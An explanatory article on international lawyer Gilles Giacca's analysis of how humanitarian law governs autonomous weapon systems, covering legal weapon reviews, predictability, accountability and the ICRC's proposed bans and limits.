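# Gilles Giacca on international humanitarian law and limits on autonomous weapons

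## Who is Gilles Giacca, and what law does he apply to autonomous weapons?

Gilles Giacca is an international lawyer who has served as a legal adviser on weapons at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to protect and assist victims of war. His field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. He has applied that law to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

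Giacca set out his views on the subject in two texts from 2016: an ICRC interview, *Why autonomous weapon systems matter in Africa*, and a paper for a conference in Sanremo, Italy, which appears in the proceedings, De Vidts and Beruto (2017), *Weapons and the International Rule of Law*. Governments had then been discussing autonomous weapons for about two years, and no IHL treaty dealt with them specifically. Giacca started from the position that existing law applies to these weapons, which does not imply that no new rules are needed. His reasoning therefore rests on duties that states already have, whatever the outcome of the negotiations. The ICRC (2026) was still raising the issue on 12 November 2026, when it published a statement in which its president called on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines".

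### Career and books

Giacca trained mostly in Geneva. The author note to his first monograph, *Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights in Armed Conflict* (2014), lists a master's degree from the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies there, a master of laws from the University of Essex, and a doctorate in international law from the University of Geneva and the Graduate Institute. Between 2006 and 2012 he worked at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law, first as a teaching assistant and then as a research fellow. By June 2013 he was at Oxford, where he became a research fellow in the Law Faculty and co-ordinated the Oxford Martin School's programme on Human Rights for Future Generations.

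Giacca's 2014 book is about what remains of the rights to work, food, water, housing, education and health when a country is at war or in violent unrest. He sets out a minimum standard that holds in all circumstances, then considers when a government may limit these rights on security grounds, whether it owes them to people outside its territory, how human rights law fits together with IHL, and what armed groups owe. He argues that an occupying power cannot excuse itself from working to realise these rights more fully on the grounds that its presence is temporary. The book won the Francis Lieber Prize for 2015. The American Society of International Law's Lieber Society gives the prize each year for outstanding publications on law and armed conflict, as the Oxford Law Faculty's *Gilles Giacca Awarded Francis Lieber Prize* explains. Giacca also co-edited a collection from the same period with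 a similar title, *Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights in International Law*, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *New publication on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights (OUP)*.

Neither book is mainly about weapons. His weapons work from the Oxford years is about the arms trade. On 2 April 2013, the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, the first international treaty to regulate transfers of conventional arms between countries. Giacca attended the negotiating conferences as the representative of Trial, a non-governmental organisation. The Oxford Law Faculty's *United Nations Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) describes a legal briefing on the text that he co-wrote within about two months of its adoption. In 2016 he published a full commentary, *The Arms Trade Treaty*, with Andrew Clapham, Stuart Casey-Maslen and Sarah Parker.

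In a review for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, D'Ascanio (2017) called the commentary the most comprehensive work on the law of the arms trade. D'Ascanio was a legal adviser at the ICRC, so the praise comes from inside the organisation that Giacca had joined. Oxford University Press, in announcing a second edition, *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2027), reports that judgments and pleadings in several countries have cited the first.

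Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state must refuse a transfer where there is a real risk of serious violations, so an official has to judge in advance what the buyer will do with the arms. Similarly, a lawyer assessing a new autonomous weapon has to predict what the weapon itself will do.

Giacca joined the ICRC sometime between October 2014 and early April 2016. He still held his Oxford post when the monograph came out in October 2014, but the faculty's notice about the prize, which the Lieber Society announced in April 2015, calls him a former fellow. He was an ICRC legal adviser by the time of the interview, in March or early April 2016, and the author note to the Arms Trade Treaty commentary places him in the ICRC's Arms Unit. The last dated record of him in the post is from September 2016, when he took part in the Sanremo conference.

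### The ICRC and its legal advisers

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and gave rise to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. It directs and co-ordinates the Movement's international work in armed conflicts and, according to its own description in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, also works to promote and strengthen IHL. In a job notice headed *Legal Adviser*, it calls itself independent and neutral and says its mandate stems essentially from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties of IHL. It cannot make law, since only states conclude treaties, and it has no court or police. Its influence depends on its legal expertise, its experience of wars and the willingness of governments and armed forces to listen to it.

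The Arms Unit, now called the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, is part of the ICRC's Legal Division. According to the ICRC's *Laurent Gisel*, it covers weapons of humanitarian concern, new technologies of warfare and the rules on fighting in general. In early 2018 the ICRC advertised a post there, also under the heading *Legal Adviser*, for someone to advise on how IHL applies to particular weapons, write reports and position papers, and prepare the organisation's submissions to treaty meetings. The adviser would also write speeches for ICRC officials and work with military and technical experts to understand what the weapons do. Individual lawyers have their own subjects. The ICRC's *Netta Goussac*, a profile of another adviser in the unit, lists the availability of arms, new technologies of warfare and the legal assessment of new weapons.

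The duties in the 2018 notice also included representing the ICRC's "positions, views and work on arms issues" to governments, armed forces, UN agencies and civil society. This is the main reason a public statement by one of these lawyers usually gives the institution's view. When Laurent Gisel, the head of the unit, addressed the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2023, he used "the ICRC" or "we" where a scholar would write "I" (Gisel, 2023). The ICRC likewise presented remarks by its legal adviser Georgia Hinds at the World Peace Forum as a humanitarian perspective that the organisation had brought to the meeting.

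An ICRC document is not evidence of what any one adviser wrote or thinks, and the limits on autonomous weapons that the ICRC recommended to states in 2021 are the institution's position. Even a text Giacca signs can mix his views with the ICRC's. In the Sanremo paper, he attributes some points to the ICRC by name and introduces others with the lawyer's phrase "it is submitted". He uses a version of that phrase when he argues that states already have a treaty duty to tell one another how they check the legality of new weapons, which reads more like his own legal argument than a settled ICRC position.

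### The rules on attacks

Some IHL treaties ban or limit a particular kind of weapon, such as biological weapons, landmines or cluster munitions. IHL also has general rules that apply to any weapon, whether or not a treaty names it. Since no IHL treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, Giacca relied on the general rules. He wrote in the Sanremo paper that the development and use of these weapons "does not occur in a legal vacuum".

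Three of the general rules come up in almost every argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a building in a town because the enemy stores ammunition in it.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. An ammunition store is a lawful target, but the bakery across the road is not. IHL also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds, so the soldiers guarding the store are no longer lawful targets once they have clearly surrendered.

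Even when the target is lawful, proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for this comparison. If the building holds most of the shells for an enemy offensive and stands at the edge of the town, the commander may be able to justify some risk to a neighbouring house. If it holds a few crates of rifles and shares a wall with an occupied block of flats, the same bomb would be unlawful. The attack is judged by the harm and advantage the commander could expect beforehand, not by the number of dead afterwards.

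Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take before and during an operation: verifying the target, reducing harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending an attack that proves unlawful. In the example, the commander must check that the building still contains ammunition, and might strike at night, when the street is empty. If a final check shows that the ammunition is gone and the building now houses a clinic, the commander must cancel the strike.

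A commander applies all three rules to facts that can change within minutes. In the interview, Giacca stresses that the duties fall on the people who plan and decide on an attack, not on a machine.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a legal review of any new weapon, checking whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Since 2014, states have also discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects.

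### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In both of his 2016 texts, Giacca uses the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system: any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking covers using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

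Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, not on how sophisticated it is. A simple sensor wired to a gun could qualify without any artificial intelligence. A drone that flies itself to an area but waits for an operator to choose the target and fire would not qualify, however advanced its navigation.

Giacca says plainly that the definition is broad and takes in some weapons that already exist. His examples, with what each does, are these:

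- missile and rocket defences, which detect incoming projectiles and shoot them down;
- "active protection" systems on vehicles, which do the same at close range for a single tank or armoured car;
- anti-personnel "sentry" weapons, which guard a fixed place such as a border or the edge of a base;
- sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle beneath them and fire at it, together with some missiles and loitering munitions (explosive drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike);
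- torpedoes, and encapsulated torpedo mines, which wait under water and release a torpedo at a passing vessel.

Most of these weapons are used against objects, and several only against other weapons in flight. Only the sentry weapons are made for use against people. Countries other than the largest military powers also produce such weapons. Giacca mentions South Africa, which has developed highly automated active protection systems for tanks.

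Governments had not agreed on a definition in 2016. Giacca reported that some governments at an ICRC expert meeting that March distinguished "automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones, while others used the words interchangeably. The definition affects which weapons the debate covers. De Vidts and Beruto record that Vinicio Mati, Italy's representative to the Conference on Disarmament, told the opening session of the Sanremo conference that Italy understood lethal autonomous weapons as systems that would be "entirely beyond human control". That excludes a missile defence battery, because its crew decides when to switch it on and can switch it off again. Italy's definition limits the debate to future weapons, while the ICRC's also covers weapons that armed forces already own, and how they use those weapons is evidence of what keeps such weapons lawful.

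This definition is too broad to determine by itself which weapons are unlawful. It covers both a ship's missile defences and a machine that hunts people through a town. Judging whether a weapon is lawful requires asking where it will operate, what it will be used against, and how well its user can foresee what it will do.

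## Why does Giacca say that people must be able to predict what a weapon will do?

Giacca argues for predictability because when a commander releases a weapon that searches for tanks by itself, nobody has yet seen the vehicle it will hit. A gunner, by contrast, fires at a tank that someone has looked at and judged a lawful target. Giacca made this argument briefly in the ICRC interview and at greater length in the Sanremo paper.

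### From human duties to predictable weapons

Since the rules on attacks bind people, not machines, Giacca holds that compliance depends on how a person uses a weapon in a particular situation. In the Sanremo paper, he calls the judgements required for compliance "inherently qualitative" and writes that they will continue to require human reasoning. He has "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could function as the rules require where they are likely to encounter civilians or other protected people.

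When a weapon selects its own targets, people make these judgements earlier. A commander normally weighs proportionality and precautions shortly before an attack, with current information about the target. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be to switch it on, hours before it fires. Part of the checking happens even earlier, in the legal review before the weapon enters service, when nobody knows which harbour or street it will be used in.

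Giacca concludes that reviewers need "a very high level of confidence" that the weapon can carry out its targeting functions lawfully. They can have that confidence only if they fully understand the weapon and can foresee its effects where the armed forces intend to use it. Its predictability must therefore be "sufficiently high to allow an accurate legal review". If the weapon is too unpredictable, the risk may rule out its use, or the state may have to limit or remove its autonomy.

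This reasoning is consistent if predictability is what makes the commander's own judgement possible. An officer who knows how a weapon will behave in an empty stretch of sea over the next hour can decide in advance that the attack will be lawful, rather than guess. Otherwise, part of the reasoning looks inconsistent, because if the law always requires human judgement, a machine's behaviour cannot replace it, however predictable the machine is.

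Programming a weapon gives a person control over only part of the targeting decision. For example, an operator may describe a class of warship, and the weapon then compares what its sensors detect with that description. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accepts much of the argument that such programming is a form of human control. He argues that selecting a target combines the operator's choice of a category with the machine's search for a member of it. But the duty to verify a target applies to the actual ship, and no one can fully verify a ship that the weapon has yet to find.

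Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch, but he thinks some of it has to happen afterwards. Both positions depend on predictability. The ICRC's requires the operator to know beforehand that whatever the weapon finds will be a lawful target, while Sari's leaves part of the checking to the machine.

In the Sanremo proceedings, Richard Moyes of the London organisation Article 36 said that reliability depends largely on the technology, but predictability also depends on how large an area a weapon covers and for how long. He feared that weapons able to operate over wider areas would broaden the legal concept of an attack so far that the commander's judgement at the outset became "effectively meaningless".

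### What a legal review examines

Article 36 lets states decide how to review new weapons. Giacca drew on a 2006 ICRC guide. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans or restricts the particular weapon. They also apply general rules, asking whether it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, is likely to have indiscriminate effects, or would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

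Giacca's list also includes likely changes in the law and "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", an old treaty formula known as the Martens Clause. Buchan (2026) rejects the clause as a separate test in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* because he thinks state practice does not support it. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because, if public conscience were an independent standard, a reviewer might have to reject a machine that targets people even if it never made a mistake.

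The evidence includes the weapon's technical description, measured performance and effects on health, so lawyers have to work with engineers and doctors. The lawyers must also consider how the armed forces expect to use the weapon. Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", which means a weapon can pass with conditions. Blaise Cathcart, then Canada's senior military lawyer, gave the Sanremo conference the example of a long-range acoustic device, in effect a huge loudspeaker. Sailors may use it to hail distant ships, but not as a weapon against people nearby, whose eardrums it could burst. Giacca expects commanders' instructions to include such conditions, for instance a restriction to a certain environment.

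He suggests that some states skip reviews because they assume they can rely on the manufacturer's tests or the seller's review. He objects that states have different legal obligations and often interpret shared ones differently. One example is cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Michael Meier, a US military lawyer, told the conference that his country had not joined the treaty banning them and still considered them lawful. Italy, which has joined the treaty and destroyed its stockpile, could not rely on an American review that approved such a weapon.

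There are technical reasons too. Buchan points out that a seller's claims about accuracy may be wrong, and that a buyer may combine the weapon with tactics the manufacturer never considered. Giacca's argument also implies that tests in a desert are poor evidence of how a weapon will behave off a crowded coast.

However, Marie Van Hoofstat, a legal adviser at the Belgian defence ministry, said on Giacca's panel that a country might not have the budget to run its own tests, and that other countries might withhold their data for security reasons. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) describes a similar problem today, in which private developers hold much of the information that reviewers need and may protect it as a trade secret.

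Even a state that can pay for tests has no standard method to follow. Giacca lists this as a separate problem, along with the open question of how reliable and predictable an autonomous weapon has to be. Meier said that an army tests a rifle a certain number of times, and asked whether it should test a computer-controlled weapon 10 thousand times or 10 million.

### One weapon in two settings

An invented example shows why the setting matters. Suppose a navy develops a weapon that patrols an area and attacks enemy warships. In trials, it wrongly attacks 1 in every 1,000 civilian vessels it meets. At that rate, the expected number of wrongful attacks (the average over many similar missions) is the number of civilian vessels it meets divided by 1,000. If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack among *n* vessels is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

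| Setting | Civilian vessels met | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 10 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Near a port | 2,000 | 2 | about 86% |

The weapon is the same in both rows, yet a navy that uses it near the port should expect to hit two civilian vessels. Approval for the open sea therefore does not cover the port. The expected number of errors also depends on how long the mission lasts. If the 2,000 vessels pass at a steady rate over ten days, limiting the mission to one day cuts the expected errors to 0.2, still twenty times the figure for the open sea.

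Even this comparison favours the weapon, because it assumes that the error rate in a port would be the same as in trials on the open sea. Those trials would mostly involve cargo ships and tankers, whereas a port also has ferries, tugs and fishing boats. If the software mistakes one type of ferry for a patrol boat, it may attack every ferry of that type.

An average error rate also doesn't settle whether an attack is proportionate. The rate counts vessels, so mistakenly attacking an empty barge counts the same as mistakenly attacking a ferry with 300 passengers. It also leaves out the harm that proportionality concerns, which is harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target, such as a warship moored beside that ferry. Even if the navy's weapon identified every warship correctly, using it in the port could be unlawful because it fires regardless of what lies alongside. The military advantage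 also varies from one target to the next.

Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy, but it also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. Anyone who saw only the first figure would badly misjudge the weapon. Trumbull does not rule out using it. An operator could make an unlawful result less likely, without improving the software, by launching the weapon only at night, keeping it 500 feet away from schools and fitting a smaller munition.

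### How much certainty is enough?

Critics often object that perfect predictability is impossible. Cathcart told the conference that reviewers work to "a balance of probability", not to certainty. He compared new weapons with young soldiers, whom armed forces train and send out even though he could not predict what each of them would do in every circumstance. Trumbull notes that the law expects reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the information available, which may be incomplete or wrong.

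Giacca's standard, "a very high level of confidence", also falls short of perfection, but it is stricter than "more likely than not". The difference matters in the port example, where the weapon is 99.9 per cent likely to behave correctly in any single encounter with a civilian vessel, but will more likely than not attack at least one over the whole mission. It therefore meets the "more likely than not" standard if one counts encounters, but not if one counts missions. Giacca puts no number on his own standard, so he leaves open exactly how confident people must be, but he is right to require more than Cathcart does.

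The comparison with soldiers is also weaker than it looks. A soldier has legal duties and may notice, at the last moment, that a boat is full of children. A software fault can also recur in every copy of a weapon, whereas one soldier's mistake does not recur in every other soldier.

### Weapons that use machine learning

In 2016, Giacca warned that weapons' effects could become harder to foresee if weapons grew more complex or had more freedom of action. In a paper on autonomous weapons and IHL, the ICRC (2026) describes both developments: looser limits on where and against what armed forces may use these weapons, and the integration of AI into targeting.

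Much of that AI relies on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Goussac and Liivoja explain that established testing methods do not transfer easily to it, because engineers may be unable to see how such a system reaches its results, and its performance may drop when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy could also tamper with that data, causing the system to misclassify targets in ways that normal tests would miss. Buchan adds that good test results may not be enough, because if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians so well, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

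His conclusion is close to Giacca's. Technical experts have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may reject the system. He imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that is accurate at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less so at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it, which would work only if the vehicle had been tested in bad weather as well as good.

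The weapon may also change after its review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that a weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. An army may then want to update the software within hours. Giacca had already included modified weapons among those that states should review, but he did not say how large a modification had to be to require a review. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, whereas Australia plans to review an autonomous weapon throughout its life, including its time in service.

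McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in the field do the first assessment, because they think one central office cannot keep up. This would save time, but a lawyer with a front-line unit is unlikely to have the engineers and test data that such a review needs. Somebody also has to check whether software retrained to recognise tanks under tyres might start attacking lorries that carry tyres.

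### Who is responsible when an attack goes wrong?

In the ICRC interview, Giacca says that a state could be liable for violations of IHL that result from its use of an autonomous weapon, as with any other weapon. Commanders and operators also remain criminally liable. He gives the example of a commander who orders the use of an anti-personnel weapon in a populated area although the weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. As long as a human takes part in the decision to deploy the weapon, he says, "there might not be an accountability gap".

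He was right to say "might". In his example, the commander knows or should know what will happen. But suppose competent reviewers have approved a weapon for a stretch of coast. The commander follows every condition they set, and the weapon sinks a ferry because of a fault that no test revealed. A human decided to deploy it, which satisfies Giacca's condition. But as Trumbull explains, the law judges combatants on the information they had, or reasonably should have had, at the time, and does not hold them strictly liable for civilian harm. War crimes also generally require intent or some other guilty state of mind, so this commander has probably committed no crime.

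The state's liability is uncertain too. If everyone acted reasonably, there may have been no violation of the rules on attacks, although the state could still be at fault if its review was inadequate. A human decision to deploy is therefore not enough to ensure that someone is responsible. Someone must also have been able to foresee the result, so predictability matters as much for responsibility as for legal review. Reviews can help with both predictability and responsibility. Once reviewers have told commanders in writing to keep a weapon away from ports, a commander who sends it to one cannot claim that the result was unforeseeable.

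### Are national reviews enough?

Few states are known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, an account of Giacca's panel at Sanremo, quotes him as saying that 174 states had joined Additional Protocol I and that between 15 and 20 states were known to carry out their own reviews. Not all of those 15 to 20 are members of the treaty, since his examples include the United States, which has not joined. Buchan still gives a figure of fewer than 20, though his source dates from 2019. On the same panel as Giacca, the Russian lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov said his contacts could not confirm that Russia's defence ministry conducted any dedicated review.

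Colonel Richard Batty, whose office reviewed weapons for the British Ministry of Defence, defended the practice of states like his. According to the Sanremo proceedings, his office gave formal legal advice at at least three points: when the ministry committed money to development, when it committed fully to buying the weapon, and when the finished equipment entered service. Two lawyers signed each piece of advice. They wanted British tests, not just those of a manufacturer or of "a country perhaps trying to sell us something", and they could ask for more data if not satisfied.

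Batty thought it natural that reviewers almost never declare a weapon illegal at the last stage. Lawyers had advised on it from the start, so rejecting it after the ministry had spent a few hundred million pounds would mean that something had gone badly wrong. He agreed that states should discuss their procedures with one another, but he did not think it "remotely realistic" to share classified material or hand weapons over for independent review.

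This is a persuasive account of how a well-resourced state can review weapons properly, but it gives outsiders no way to check that the state has done so. A review office would reject very few weapons whether it corrected every legal problem early or approved whatever the engineers proposed, and Britain publishes no statistics on its reviews. Giacca accepts that states have military and commercial reasons for secrecy, and he encourages them to disclose how they conduct reviews rather than the results.

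Some states now share their national practices voluntarily. In March 2025, government experts presented theirs at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). During the drafting of Additional Protocol I, some states had already proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the proposal did not win broad support, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

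Giacca concedes that reviews "do not provide all the answers" and sees them as a complement to talks between states. One reason, according to Goussac and Liivoja, is that reviewers apply existing law and cannot create new standards. One state's reviewers may decide that a weapon needs constant human supervision while another's decide that a well-written target profile is enough, and neither side can use Article 36 to show that the other is wrong.

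## What limits did the ICRC propose in 2021, and do they cover AI that only advises?

A treaty could settle disagreements that national reviewers cannot, and in 2021 the ICRC asked governments to negotiate one. It had first raised public concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and had called for international limits on them since 2015, without saying whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In a position paper dated 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules. Peter Maurer, its president at the time, announced the position in a speech to diplomats, according to Moyes's organisation, Article 36.

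### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC recommended that states should:

1. prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
2. prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons;
3. regulate the design and use of all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits.

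Because of the words "or used", both bans depend on how a weapon is used as well as how it was built. A weapon made to destroy tanks would come under the second ban if a unit reset it to target soldiers. It would come under the first if a commander sent it somewhere so unfamiliar that nobody could foresee what it would hit. Weapons that neither ban covers, such as a ship's missile defences, would stay lawful within limits. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Gisel stressed in August 2026 that the ICRC was not asking states to ban all autonomous weapons.

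The first ban would mostly spell out what IHL already requires. A weapon is unlawful if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law demands. The ICRC applies this rule to autonomous weapons whose users cannot reasonably anticipate what will make them fire. That could happen if the software kept learning after launch and changed what it treats as a target. The ICRC does not say how well users must understand a weapon, just as Giacca put no number on his "very high level of confidence".

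For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposed four kinds of limit:

| Limit on | What it could mean | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships | The target stops being a military objective after launch, or a similar civilian object triggers the strike |
| Duration, area and scale | Short missions over a small area, with few strikes | Conditions change after the user has judged the attack lawful |
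| Situations of use | Only places without civilians or civilian objects | A civilian vehicle triggers a strike, or a strike on a lawful target harms civilians nearby |
| Human supervision | An operator who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time | Nobody notices or stops an attack that has become unlawful |

The ICRC based these limits on what armed forces mostly do already. It says most existing autonomous weapons select their own targets only for short periods, and many are fixed in place. The limits also have to be applied together. A warship is military by nature, so the limit on targets alone would let the navy in the earlier example send its weapon into a busy port, but the limit on situations of use would prohibit that.

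In 2021 the ICRC offered several of these limits as examples and said it wanted to discuss with states exactly what the rules should cover. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, is firmer. It also includes a fallback rule that weapons people cannot supervise or switch off in time must have an effective way of destroying or disabling themselves.

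### The case against targeting people

The ICRC gives both legal and ethical reasons for the second ban. Legally, a person's protection depends on their conduct and intentions, which can change in seconds. A tank stays a tank throughout a mission, but a soldier may surrender or collapse from wounds between the weapon's launch and its strike.

The ICRC gives several examples in the 2025 paper. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base loses protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle to raise both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to aim it.

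The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which these weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. An army that released large numbers of them, when they could not recognise that someone was surrendering or wounded, might also break the rule against denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

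The ethical reasons would apply even if the weapon made no mistakes. In 2021 the ICRC argued that a morally responsible decision to kill requires a human being to deliberate. Without that deliberation, nobody recognises the dignity of the person who dies. A soldier may also hold fire when the law would allow a shot, and a weapon that works from a target profile removes that chance of restraint. The ICRC called killing by such a weapon "death by algorithm". The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) adds the concern that automated force will be unfair because it will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it.

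The legal and ethical reasons support different conclusions. The legal ones depend on what sensors and software can do, so better technology could weaken them. They are also weaker in a fenced strip of border that no civilian can enter, although an enemy soldier there may still surrender. To justify a permanent ban without exceptions, the ICRC also needs either the ethical argument or a practical reason to prefer a simple rule. Yet in its 2025 paper, the ICRC sets ethics aside as outside the paper's scope and bases most of its case for the ban on the risk of violations.

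The two papers are also in some tension. In 2021 the ICRC wrote that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with machine processes. In 2025 it insisted that a human always decides to attack. Both can be true if an officer decides to attack whoever fits a description, but nobody makes a decision about the particular person who fits it. This is the most defensible version of the ethical argument because it doesn't depend on the claim that machines make decisions.

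### How far the position goes beyond Giacca's texts

Giacca's concern with predictability appears throughout the 2021 position, but the call for new treaty prohibitions goes further than his 2016 texts. There he left the remedy mainly to each state, whose reviewers could restrict a weapon or reduce its autonomy. The 2021 position would take some of those choices away from national reviewers, who could not approve an autonomous weapon for use against people even if it proved reliable in tests.

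The ICRC was more cautious in 2016. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), which it presented to a CCW meeting that April, it described its thinking as still evolving. The same month, Kathleen Lawand, then head of its arms unit, told a London audience that the ICRC had called on states to set limits on autonomy, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*. The ethical argument has at least a small precedent in Giacca's paper, since he lists the Martens Clause, which refers to public conscience, among the things for reviewers to consider.

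The two accounts also differ on sentry weapons. Giacca listed them among existing autonomous weapons. The ICRC reported in 2021 that, to its knowledge, the sentry guns at certain borders and bases picked out people automatically but still needed a person to authorise each use of force. Companies had offered versions that did not. It knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel landmines, which most states had already banned. If that was right, the second ban would have taken away almost nothing that armies were then using.

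The 2021 paper names no individual author, and there is no known record of Giacca explaining or defending it.

### What the person who activates the weapon must judge

The October 2025 paper is mainly about existing law, and it gives more detail on what that law requires of people. A machine may carry out technical tasks, such as matching a radar signature. But the ICRC holds that a person must judge, for the particular context, whether the attack is lawful, including whether those tasks are good enough to make it so.

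When that judgement must be made depends on when an attack begins. Suppose an officer activates a weapon at noon, and it fires at three vehicles before dusk. Lawyers disagree about whether this is one attack or three, and whether it starts at noon or when the first vehicle appears. The ICRC argues that there are three attacks and that all began at noon, when the weapon stopped needing human intervention. It cites a 1996 CCW protocol on landmines, which similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

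Under this demanding reading, the officer must be satisfied at noon that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time before dusk, will be lawful. The officer must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, such as a market opening at three. Nobody could do this for a whole city over a week, which is why the ICRC thinks the limits on targets, area and duration follow largely from existing law. Its reading also partly answers Moyes's fear that armed forces would stretch the concept of an attack, because the officer cannot treat a whole afternoon's strikes as one event and judge them in general terms.

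The paper applies the same approach to each of the main rules:

- Under distinction, the kind of target matters. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. One that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.
- Under proportionality, the user must normally justify each strike by its own military advantage. Strikes count together only if they belong to one operation, as when several loitering munitions attack radars during an assault on an air-defence system.
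- Under precautions, a self-deactivation feature does not by itself fulfil the user's duties. If another weapon would let a person stop the strike or warn civilians, and using it is feasible, the law may require the commander to choose it.

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they react faster than people can. On the ICRC's reading, a commander cannot use that speed as an excuse for failing to intervene if a slower weapon would have worked.

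### Would a ban forbid weapons that spare civilians?

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new treaty because they say existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Applied to the ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, the objection is that the ban is unnecessary where the rules on attacks already forbid such use, and takes away a legitimate means of fighting where they allow it.

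The ICRC says that states disagree about what existing law forbids. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, quotes its warning that some states may develop and use weapons that others consider incompatible with international humanitarian law. A general rule also leaves the user to decide each case, often in secret and under pressure. If a treaty bans a type of weapon, outsiders can more easily check whether an army owns it.

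The second half is harder to answer, and the ICRC relies partly on precedent. Landmines that a victim sets off are a crude form of autonomous weapon. States agreed rules on them in the CCW in 1980 and added stricter ones in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most states found even these too weak to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those mines. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. States that joined the ban gave up some uses the general rules would have allowed, such as a well-fenced minefield around a base, because they thought the overall harm was too great.

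The ICRC concedes that the mine ban has not eliminated mines, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. It considers the 1995 ban on blinding lasers more successful because states agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers on the battlefield. That is a good reason to act early, but states would then have to decide without evidence of how the weapons would perform in war.

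Supporters of autonomous weapons say that a machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would, because it does not panic or take revenge. The ICRC replied in 2021 that people use weapons in both cases, so the relevant comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who use a weapon without choosing them. It argued that any difficulty people have in foreseeing the effects of an attack gets worse when they do not know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

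The ICRC is right about the comparison, but its conclusion does not always hold. Suppose enemy jamming has cut the link to remote-controlled drones, and the only alternative to an autonomous drone is to shell a trench beside a village. A drone limited to striking people carrying rifles in that trench for the next five minutes might kill fewer villagers than the shells. Shells cannot recognise surrender either. The gun crew can cease fire when white flags appear, but someone watching the trench might also be able to recall the drone, if the recall link still works. This objection to the ICRC's conclusion is weaker for a weapon that searches a district for hours, because what the commander knew at launch soon goes out of date.

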